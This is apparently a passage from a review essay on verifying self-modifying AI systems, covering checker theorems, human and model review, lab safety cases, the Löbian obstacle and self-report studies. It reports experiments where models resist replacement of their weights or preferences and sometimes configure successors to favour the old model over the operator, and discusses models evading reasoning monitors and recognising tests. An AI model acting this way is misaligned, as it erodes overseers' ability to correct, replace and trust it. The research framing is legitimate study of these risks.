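This verifier is a yes-or-no rule based only on the size of the change. The theorem doesn't apply to it because no harmful change is smaller than 4, so harmful and safe changes don't fully overlap in size. Engineers therefore need to find a region that contains no harmful changes, and calling the checker a verifier doesn't provide one.

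The region may also contain few improvements. Scrivens counts every accepted safe change as useful, even if it makes the system no better, and small adjustments around one design may not improve it much. He tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, and counted a version as safe if its score for predicting text did not worsen too much. All 50 versions he sampled from inside the region were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 from outside it. He estimated the maximum effect of a change from random samples and added a safety factor, so the result doesn't prove that every version in the region is safe.

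### Better search or a wider range of tasks

Even a real increase in the score doesn't by itself show whether the system finds acceptable solutions faster or can now use solutions that were previously off limits. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) separates these two effects in an experiment with small programs.

Each program combines four or eight on/off inputs in a tree of AND, OR and XOR operators. Every operator starts as AND, and a repair agent tries to make the program match a target program by changing the operators it is allowed to edit. A verifier compares the repaired program with the target on every possible input. One search method tries candidates in a fixed order. The other uses the same order but remembers the inputs on which earlier candidates failed and skips any candidate that would fail on them too.

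With eight inputs and permission to edit all seven operators, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible targets. The first method called the verifier 1,094 times on average before it found the right program, and the second called it 10.42 times. The experiment included 36,864 paired runs in total, and both methods could reach the same targets. The verifier call counts don't include the work of filtering out candidates, so computing time need not fall by the same factor.

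A change in permissions, by contrast, can change which targets the agent is able to find. Under the old permissions, the agent could edit only the bottom row of operators, so the top one was always AND. Suppose the target with four inputs is "the first two are both on, or the last two are both on". When only the first two are on, the target outputs 1. But AND, OR and XOR all give 0 when both inputs are off, so the operator for the last two inputs gives 0, and so does the AND at the top. No search method can find the target until someone lets the agent edit the top operator.

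Lu used no neural network, and the verifier could check these small programs completely, so the numbers don't predict how coding agents will behave. But the distinction still applies to the reservoir. Searching for valve settings faster and gaining permission to open the emergency gates could both raise the program's score in simulated floods. But the permission also allows actions the program could never take before, so the engineers need to check what it might do with the gates.

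### Whether a human reviewer escapes the theorem

Moser and colleagues point out that their theorems don't apply to a checker that consults a human, because such a checker is not a computable procedure that always stops. They conclude that designers should base some decisions on something outside the automatic process. They are right about the theorems' scope, since q has to run the checker and can't run a person.

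But q may predict the reviewer's verdict. Suppose an engineer follows a written checklist, and q contains a program that correctly predicts her verdict on q. q can then behave badly if it predicts approval and well if it predicts rejection, so she will be wrong either way. A human reviewer therefore avoids this problem only if q can't predict her. This protection is limited, like keeping a checker's code secret. She will be harder to predict if she can investigate in ways that nobody planned.

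Even if the reviewer avoids the trap, she may still misjudge other proposals. Suppose a proposed program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and outputs 1 if it finds one. This program is better than p only if the conjecture is false. To be right about every proposal, a reviewer would have to settle this and every similar question. A sensible reviewer would reject such proposals or postpone a decision, so she would sometimes miss improvements, as automatic checkers do.

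People can still improve the decision by finding new evidence. In the six-task example, a reviewer could ask for a longer test or notice that the new versions fail tasks that the original solved. At the reservoir, she could inspect a spillway that the simulator leaves out, or ask whether the program has the right goal. A program could do some of this too. Having new information and the authority to act on it matters more than whether the reviewer's reasoning is computable.

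Reviewers may not have enough time to look for such evidence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as its model Claude wrote more code. If a change takes eight hours to write and two to review, review is a fifth of the total time. If a model cuts the writing to half an hour, review becomes four fifths of the total, and the company has a strong reason to let a model do some of the reviewing.

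Asking a model for several verdicts doesn't necessarily make its review reliable. Lu proves that if a checker is right at least two thirds of the time on each case, and repeated checks are independent, a majority vote makes errors rare. With 83 checks, the probability of an error is below 1%. But a model that misunderstands a particular change may be wrong about it most of the time, and a majority vote will then make the wrong verdict more likely.

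In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It noted that these figures came from ratings by its own models. The ratings didn't approve any changes, but a company might use such figures to decide how much human oversight its research needs. If the models overlook the same human contributions when they do the work and when they rate it, the figure will be too high. Comparing a sample of the ratings with ratings by people who know the projects could reveal this error.

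### How laboratories approve changes

People still decide whether to make major changes to leading AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. Reinforcement learning changes a model by rewarding some of its behaviour, so this documentation would help people judge whether to keep changing the model's decision procedure.

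OpenAI would like the documents to become safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. A safety case should still be a clear argument that others can check, and ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

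Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and each could veto the training run. The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers (*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). Suppose each of three reviewers misses a serious problem 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But they read the same document, so a misleading test result could fool all of them. Vetoes also block safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of safe runs, the three together will block about 27% of them, again assuming independence.

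The guidelines would make managers' performance reviews depend partly on the quality of their safety cases and their response to incidents. A training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. Developers would also need to be able to trace where they had used a misaligned model to generate data or grade other models, because its errors could have affected those models.

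Other parts of the guidelines are meant to keep the evidence reliable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that automatic graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade people who monitor that reasoning. Developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and they should set limits beyond which a run can't continue. A model that recognises a test could behave well only while the test lasts. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of the model.

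OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model can move from research to internal use, and from there to public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may take part in these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is some evidence that the reviews can stop a release, although the reviewers belong to the organisation that wants to release the models.

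InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's leaders want companies across the industry to prove they have adequate safeguards before their models cross set capability thresholds. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more capable without reaching the next perplexity threshold, so the proposal includes other evaluations. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity scores, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce the thresholds or what part governments would play.

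## How far the results about formal agents apply to learned systems

A theorem about formal agents holds for every system that meets its assumptions, however engineers built the system. How far these results apply to learned systems therefore depends on which assumptions those systems meet. The managers who would review OpenAI's safety cases, and the programs that compare test scores, approve changes without a proof in any formal theory, but the work on formal agents could still be relevant to them.

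### Four differences

| | Formal agent | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Axioms and a utility function, written out in full | Partly a written test, partly judgement stored in a trained network |
| Access to its own workings | A complete description of itself that it can reason from | Readable software around a network that nobody fully understands |
| Approval | A valid proof | A score, a statistical result or a model's opinion |
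| Judge | Often part of what the agent may rewrite | Sometimes a separate program, sometimes the network under training |

Some theorems apply even when the standard for judging proposals isn't written down. Moser and colleagues showed that no checker that always halts is right about every proposal. This covers trained networks too, because a network that always returns a verdict is a program that halts. Other theorems require more formal structure, such as a utility function that the agent maximises, in the result of Everitt and colleagues, or a theory T in which the agent proves things, in the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the reservoir's engineers ask a language model whether a new version of the program is better. They can't simply read the standard the model applies, because it is somewhere in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. There may be no utility function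 that fits all its answers.

The model has only partial access to that standard too. A Gödel machine's axioms describe its software bit by bit, so the machine can derive how the software will behave. A coding agent can read the program files around its language model, and someone could also give it the model's weights, but it can't work out from them which storms it would misjudge. It can run a copy of itself on simulated storms, but this shows only how it handles those storms.

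Approval based on evidence has one advantage over proof, because later evidence can outweigh an earlier test, and a learned system that keeps its old versions can then withdraw the approval. A proof in T remains a proof in T even after observations show that T describes the river wrongly.

The last difference, whether the judge is separate, depends on the design. The Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark stays the same whatever the agent does to its own code. But if one network both controls the valve and assesses proposals, training it for one job can change how it does the other. Hao and Ho (2026) found a change of this kind in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*. They trained versions of each of five language models with public weights on 1,200 questions and answers about what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the version, the model learned that it is its weights, the running process,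 the family of related models, the goal it pursues, or its stable preferences. Hao and Ho filtered preferences, intentions and value judgements out of the training text.

Hao and Ho then asked every version to approve or decline changes to itself, which nothing in the training had concerned. In their model-by-model results, the original models declined to have their weights replaced in an average of 53% of the answers that reached a decision, and versions that had learned to identify with their weights declined in 71%. Their summary instead reports a rise of 45 percentage points, which is closer to a comparison with the other trained versions than with the original models. Versions that identified with their model family declined a change of preferences in 41% of answers, compared with 97% for the original models.

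Engineers can avoid this by freezing a copy of the old network and using it as the checker, but that checker never improves, and replacing it brings back the original problem.

### Whether Löb's theorem matters without proofs

Some people consider the Löbian obstacle irrelevant to learned systems because these systems don't act on proofs, can tolerate some mistakes, and can check their successors by experience.

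Nearly all learned systems avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. The theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving that whatever it proves is true, but a program that installs whatever scores higher never needs to prove this. Armstrong showed that the obstacle also doesn't arise when high probability replaces proof. It can still arise in some learned systems, such as one where a language model writes new versions of the system but a proof checker has to approve them. If a new version relies on the same theory as the checker, the checker can't justify it by arguing that whatever the theory proves is true.

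Fallenstein and Soares expected similar difficulties outside formal logic, because the reasoning behind the procrastination paradox requires only that an agent trust its successor enough, whatever the basis for that trust. A coding agent reasons this way if it leaves a repair to its next version because it considers that version competent.

The circularity also remains, because an agent uses its own reasoning system to decide that future versions of that system will be safe. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Ramana Kumar describes the problem in terms of beliefs that are plausible on the available evidence but may be false. If the reservoir program underestimates snowmelt, it will also underestimate the damage that a successor with the same fault would do. The early theory offers little help here. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the forum post that announced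 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, describes the paper's extension to probability and expected utility as "very crude".

Whether a system can tolerate mistakes is more controversial. Critics of the research ask why ordinary confidence isn't enough, since people predict their own and each other's behaviour fairly well without proofs. They add that engineers already verify complicated programs without running into Löb's theorem, by choosing programs that are easy to verify.

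The reservoir program could do the same by dividing the water level into ten bands and the inflow into five, which gives 50 combinations. It would then draw an arrow from one combination to another whenever a new valve formula could lead from any point in the first to any point in the second. If the description of the river is right and no chain of arrows leads from the present combination to an overflow, the formula is safe. The program would also reject some safe formulas, because a chain of arrows can represent a sequence of events that could never happen.

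Defenders of the research accept such methods for a particular formula. They worry about a successor that will design its own successors, using principles nobody has discovered yet. The designers of the first version can't examine the millionth, so they have to argue that every version builds only safe successors because a version with the same property built it. A proof-based program can't complete this argument about itself.

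The defenders also think that a very long series of rewrites demands more confidence than ordinary reasoning provides. One example is a computer simulation of someone's brain that makes billions of small changes to itself, hoping to become far more intelligent and keep the same values. Even a careful person would probably either let through a ruinous mistake or give up because so few changes seemed safe enough. If the total risk from a billion equally risky changes is 5%, each can have only about a 1 in 20 billion chance of disaster. Engineers would need about 60 billion trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is that low.

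This calculation treats every change as a separate chance of permanent harm, but many changes are easy to reverse, and later checks can catch some errors that earlier ones missed. Proofs don't bring the risk down to 1 in 20 billion either, because the chance that the axioms leave out something important about the dam is surely much higher. The argument shows that ordinary testing can't support a huge number of irreversible changes, but it doesn't show that proofs can.

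This dispute rests on whether any way of reasoning is both as flexible as human judgement and reliable enough for a series of self-modifications. The critics take human reasoning as a sign that one probably exists. The defenders doubt that AI researchers would find it by accident, and they study logic because they think such reasoning may resemble it.

The remaining source of evidence is experience, but a flood season tests how a new version sets the valve and provides little evidence about which proposals it would approve. The engineers can test its approvals separately, on old proposals whose results they know. They can also let it rewrite itself for several rounds in a simulator and examine its descendants, much as the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its clade. These tests become less informative as later proposals differ more from those tested, and they can't replace caution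 where one failure would destroy the dam.

Löb's theorem rarely applies to learned systems, so people who call it irrelevant to them are mostly right. The case that learned systems have no problem of self-trust is weaker, because a learned system still has to rely on its own judgement, or its successor's, in situations unlike those anyone has tested.

### Whether to solve the problem now

Researchers who agree that there is a problem may still disagree about when anyone has to solve it. Paul Christiano discusses this in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on Arbital. He describes the task as building an agent that is willing to modify itself and very probably keeps pursuing the same goal. He asks why such an agent, if it can't formally trust its own reasoning, should even believe that its continued existence is valuable. His question fits the embedded view, on which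 keeping the present code also requires a justification.

Christiano's argument, and later discussions with Yudkowsky and Soares, changed Fallenstein's mind considerably. In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein considers starting with an agent that is about as good as a person at mathematical philosophy. The agent would go through perhaps tens of significant improvements, becoming 10 or 100 times more intelligent on some relevant scale, before it invented and approved a way of making decisions reliable enough for rapid self-improvement.

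This plan makes the early risks much easier to manage. If the total risk is limited to 5%, having 30 improvements instead of a billion allows each one a risk of about 1 in 600. About 1,800 representative trials without a failure would establish that, and people could also review every change. But Fallenstein's first reaction was that the initial agent was probably too difficult to create. The last step is also risky, because people would have to trust a system much more intelligent than they are to approve a framework they might not understand.

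A program can make some changes without trusting a long line of successors. A comment in the discussion of *Trustworthy automated philosophy* points out that it can prove that its new verifier outputs only theorems the old one would have output, without proving anything about the code that may later replace the new verifier. Each later replacement needs its own proof, as it did in the theorem prover Milawa.

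Christiano commented that he would not be surprised if machines did the great majority of today's AI research tasks long before AI was broadly as capable as people. If that happens, self-improvement may increase gradually, and there may be no single starting agent to examine.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes a political reason for waiting. In its scenario, AI systems that remain under their operators' control help negotiate an international treaty, and researchers use the peace that follows to solve the foundational problems and build an AI that can provably improve itself safely. This assumes that operators can keep control of very capable systems before anyone has solved those problems.

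Abram Demski thinks the research should continue now. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he argues that tiling theorems could help explain when an AI system will preserve its own safety features, when people can justifiably trust it, and when it will choose to interfere with human decisions. Requiring decision theories to tile also rules out many proposals that would otherwise look good.

Demski's argument applies even if no one lets an AI system modify itself. If a system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its operators are in effect working against it, because they must never give it that chance. Demski would prefer constraints that the system would keep even if it could remove them. A developer can aim for this whether the system uses proofs or was trained on data.

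Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He expects probabilistic results to be strong enough, and he would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than prove that each of its actions is safe. He argues that the theory of tiling may become useful with more work, but admits that its results are very theoretical and have a long way to go before they can give developers advice that isn't obvious. He says the most accessible open problems mainly concern AI systems whose values are completely specified, which excludes today's language models.

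In the comments, a reader says he would be more excited about a theory of systems in which the learning algorithm stays fixed while the part it trains becomes very capable, which he thinks describes current deep learning. Demski replies that if nobody understands the algorithm that training has produced, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views on self-improvement. He thinks a theorem about what training eventually converges to wouldn't help, because convergence would take too long. Demski gives no evidence that present models contain such agents, but his reply shows that a fixed training method doesn't guarantee that whatever judges self-modifications will stay fixed.

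### What a faithful self-model would add

A system that understood how it works could perhaps predict the effects of a rewrite instead of waiting for test results. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that self-improving systems lack a faithful model of their own functioning, meaning an internal representation of how they process inputs, make mistakes and respond to their own modifications.

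Their theorems are about a program that contains a description of its own code. The program simulates this code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and outputs a modified version, which runs next. They prove that:

- such a program can turn into any other program through a finite series of rewrites
- a self-contained program that can carry out any edit to itself must contain a complete description of itself and a part that reads the description
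- no procedure that always stops can decide in general whether a rewrite is an improvement
- if the program's evaluator accepts only rewrites with a Gödel machine's kind of proof, and a suitable proof searcher proposes them, it makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine.

To prove the first statement, Zhang and colleagues give the program a rewriting routine that tries every possible text in turn and an evaluator that accepts everything. The theorem therefore shows what a program could become with a suitable routine, but a program whose routine always returns the program's existing code will never change.

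The same qualification applies to their conclusion that no safety rule inside the program is structurally guaranteed, so something outside the program's reach has to enforce it. A program that rejects every change to its safety rule and to the code that does the rejecting will keep both as long as that code works correctly. But the designers then depend on the code having no loophole. An outside barrier, like the protected layer in Wu and colleagues' work, gives them a second defence.

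The theorem about self-description applies only to programs that get none of their code from outside. Operators can give a coding agent its own files, so it doesn't need to contain a description of them.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that an AI system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with the introspective design they describe. They also suggest that the lack of a self-model explains why systems can't certify their own future reasoning, why no procedure can recognise every improvement, and why real systems stop improving.

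Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain the Löbian obstacle or the theorem of Moser and colleagues. A Gödel machine has a complete description of its software and still meets the Löbian obstacle, and the theorem still applies to a checker that can read every line of a proposal. Poor self-knowledge is a more plausible explanation for the limits of real systems. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which language models revised their own answers without outside feedback and stopped improving after a few rounds, or got worse. Poor self-knowledge could explain this, but so could the lack of new information about which answers were right.

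A language model's weights are stored in a finite file, which a computer can copy without error. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless doubt that a model can describe itself exactly, because its weights are numerical and small errors would build up over repeated rewrites. The difficulty is instead working out from the weights what the model will do. Running the copy avoids this difficulty for any particular input, and Zhang and colleagues' theorems define introspection as running one's own code for a limited time. A coding agent that tests a copy of itself comes close to this, even if it can't say anything accurate about how it works.

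### What language models can report about themselves

A system that could describe its own workings accurately would save its engineers many tests. Zhang and colleagues review experiments on whether systems can do this, and the results conflict.

Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour in new cases significantly better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. This suggests that the first model had information about itself that an outside observer lacked.

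Song and colleagues, also in 2025, looked for the same advantage in 21 models and didn't find it. They compared the probabilities that each model gives to sentences with its answers to questions about those sentences. The answers matched the model's own probabilities no better than they matched those of a sufficiently similar model. In another experiment, models could estimate the setting that controls how random their output is, but they could estimate it equally well for another model. Song and colleagues concluded that a report counts as introspection only if the model gets the information in a way that is more reliable or takes less computation than observation from outside.

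If the reservoir's network can predict its own mistakes only as well as a second network trained on its record, engineers can use the second network's predictions and don't need to trust the first network's reports about itself.

Other experiments change a model and test whether it notices. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow certain policies, such as taking risks, and found that the models could describe those policies. Vaugrante and colleagues (2026) found that misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, which matched their behavior. Both results suggest self-reports can serve as an extra warning, but Vaugrante and colleagues caution against relying on them because a deceptive model could give false reports.

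A model may also notice a change without being able to correct for it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to detect patterns that experimenters had added to the network's internal activity, but the patterns still influenced the models. Lindsey's 2026 results on Claude models depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and on which layer of the network he examined. A checker with abilities like these might report that something had affected its judgement and still give the wrong verdict.

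Hao and Ho's results show how easily training can change what a model says about itself. The researchers told each model about an identical deployment running separately, and asked whether that deployment was the model itself or a different individual. The original models identified it as themselves in less than 1% of answers. After training, the figure was 70% for versions that identified with their weights, 80% for those that identified with their goals, 83% for preferences and 0% for the running process. These figures don't measure accuracy, since people disagree about the right answer. But the models can hardly have learned the answer by inspecting themselves, because the training text had defined what each model was.

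### What five models chose for their successors

Hao and Ho also gave the models imaginary choices about a successor. In one scenario, a model has developed a more capable successor at the operator's request, and the operator will retire the old model but keep a backup. The model decides whether the successor will see itself as a continuation of the old model, as a separate individual that follows the operator, or as a separate individual that puts the old model's instructions before the operator's.

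In another scenario, the successor's training data include six groups of examples, each with a different account of an AI system's identity. The model can keep the groups equal in size or raise one to half of the total.

| What "I" refers to | Successor follows operator | Successor is a continuation | Successor puts old model first | Raised the group with its own view of identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
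| Original models | 96% | 4% | 0% | Not applicable |
| Weights | 85% | 11% | 4% | 77% |
| Running process | 86% | 10% | 4% | 69% |
| Model family | 43% | 48% | 8% | 88% |
| Goal | 46% | 44% | 10% | 77% |
| Preferences | 41% | 43% | 17% | 67% |

A short description of what a model is, with no instruction about successors, had a large effect on the training data it chose for a successor. The original models brought up the goal group in 36% of answers and each of the other five groups in 13% or fewer.

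In the scenario's text, the operator lets the model decide how to configure the successor and gives no instruction about it. Choosing a continuation therefore disobeys no one, although Hao and Ho describe it as going against the operator's instruction. Fewer answers have the successor put the old model first, but these are more troubling because that option directly reduces the operator's authority.

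A third scenario tests whether a model aims for a successor that shares its view of identity or one that keeps the feature it identifies with. Versions trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences kept that feature in 94%, 98% and 96% of answers respectively, and they rarely gave the successor their view of identity without the feature. Hao and Ho take this as evidence that the models wanted to continue themselves.

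Two comparisons weaken that interpretation. The original models already kept their preferences in 98% of answers, so training didn't create this tendency. Hao and Ho also asked some models to configure the successor of an unrelated deployment. The gpt-oss version that identified with its preferences kept the existing preferences in 88% of answers for its own successor and 90% for the unrelated one, so it may simply tend to keep whatever preferences are already in place. The difference was larger for Meta's Muse model, which kept them in 95% of answers for its own successor and 72% for the unrelated one.

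All these answers come from multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The original gpt-oss model also refused to answer many of the questions, so the results don't show how often a model would interfere with a real successor.

Hao and Ho's results show a limit to the comparison with formal agents. In the theory of Everitt and colleagues, a realistic agent preserves its goal because it calculates that doing so serves the goal best. Hao and Ho gave their models no new goal, but when they changed the description of the self, many of the models changed which features they protected. Predicting what a learned system will preserve therefore requires knowing how training has shaped its idea of itself, as well as knowing its goal.

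### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A Gödel machine's proof shows why it approved a rewrite. When a language model approves a change and explains why, the network outputs both the verdict and the explanation, and nothing ensures that the explanation describes what produced the verdict. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that a model's expressions of uncertainty may only repeat how people write when they are uncertain.

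A language model's verdict can depend very little on the content it is judging. Hao and Ho used a language model to classify other models' answers. In a pilot with numbers as labels, it chose "1" for about 90% of the answers, whatever they contained. When Hao and Ho replaced the numbers with words such as "approve" and "decline", its classifications agreed closely with people's. If the reservoir's engineers used such a model as a checker and "1" meant "accept", it might approve almost every proposal and still write a sensible paragraph about each one.

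Engineers can test an explanation by changing the facts it mentions. Suppose the checker's stated reason for approving a new version is that it handles snowmelt better. The engineers can resubmit the proposal with worse snowmelt results. If the checker still approves it, better snowmelt results weren't necessary for approval, though they may have been one of several sufficient reasons. The engineers can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. If the verdict changes, the explanation left out a cause.

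It is safer to base the decision on something other than the model's explanation, such as the statistical test of Wu and colleagues. Whatever the model's real reason for proposing a change, a worse-scoring change can then be accepted only by chance, within the error budget.

But the reason still matters for anything the test doesn't measure. In Hao and Ho's scenario about training data, every mixture leads to the same task performance, so a test of that performance couldn't distinguish between them. The model's own preference would then determine what its successor learned about itself.
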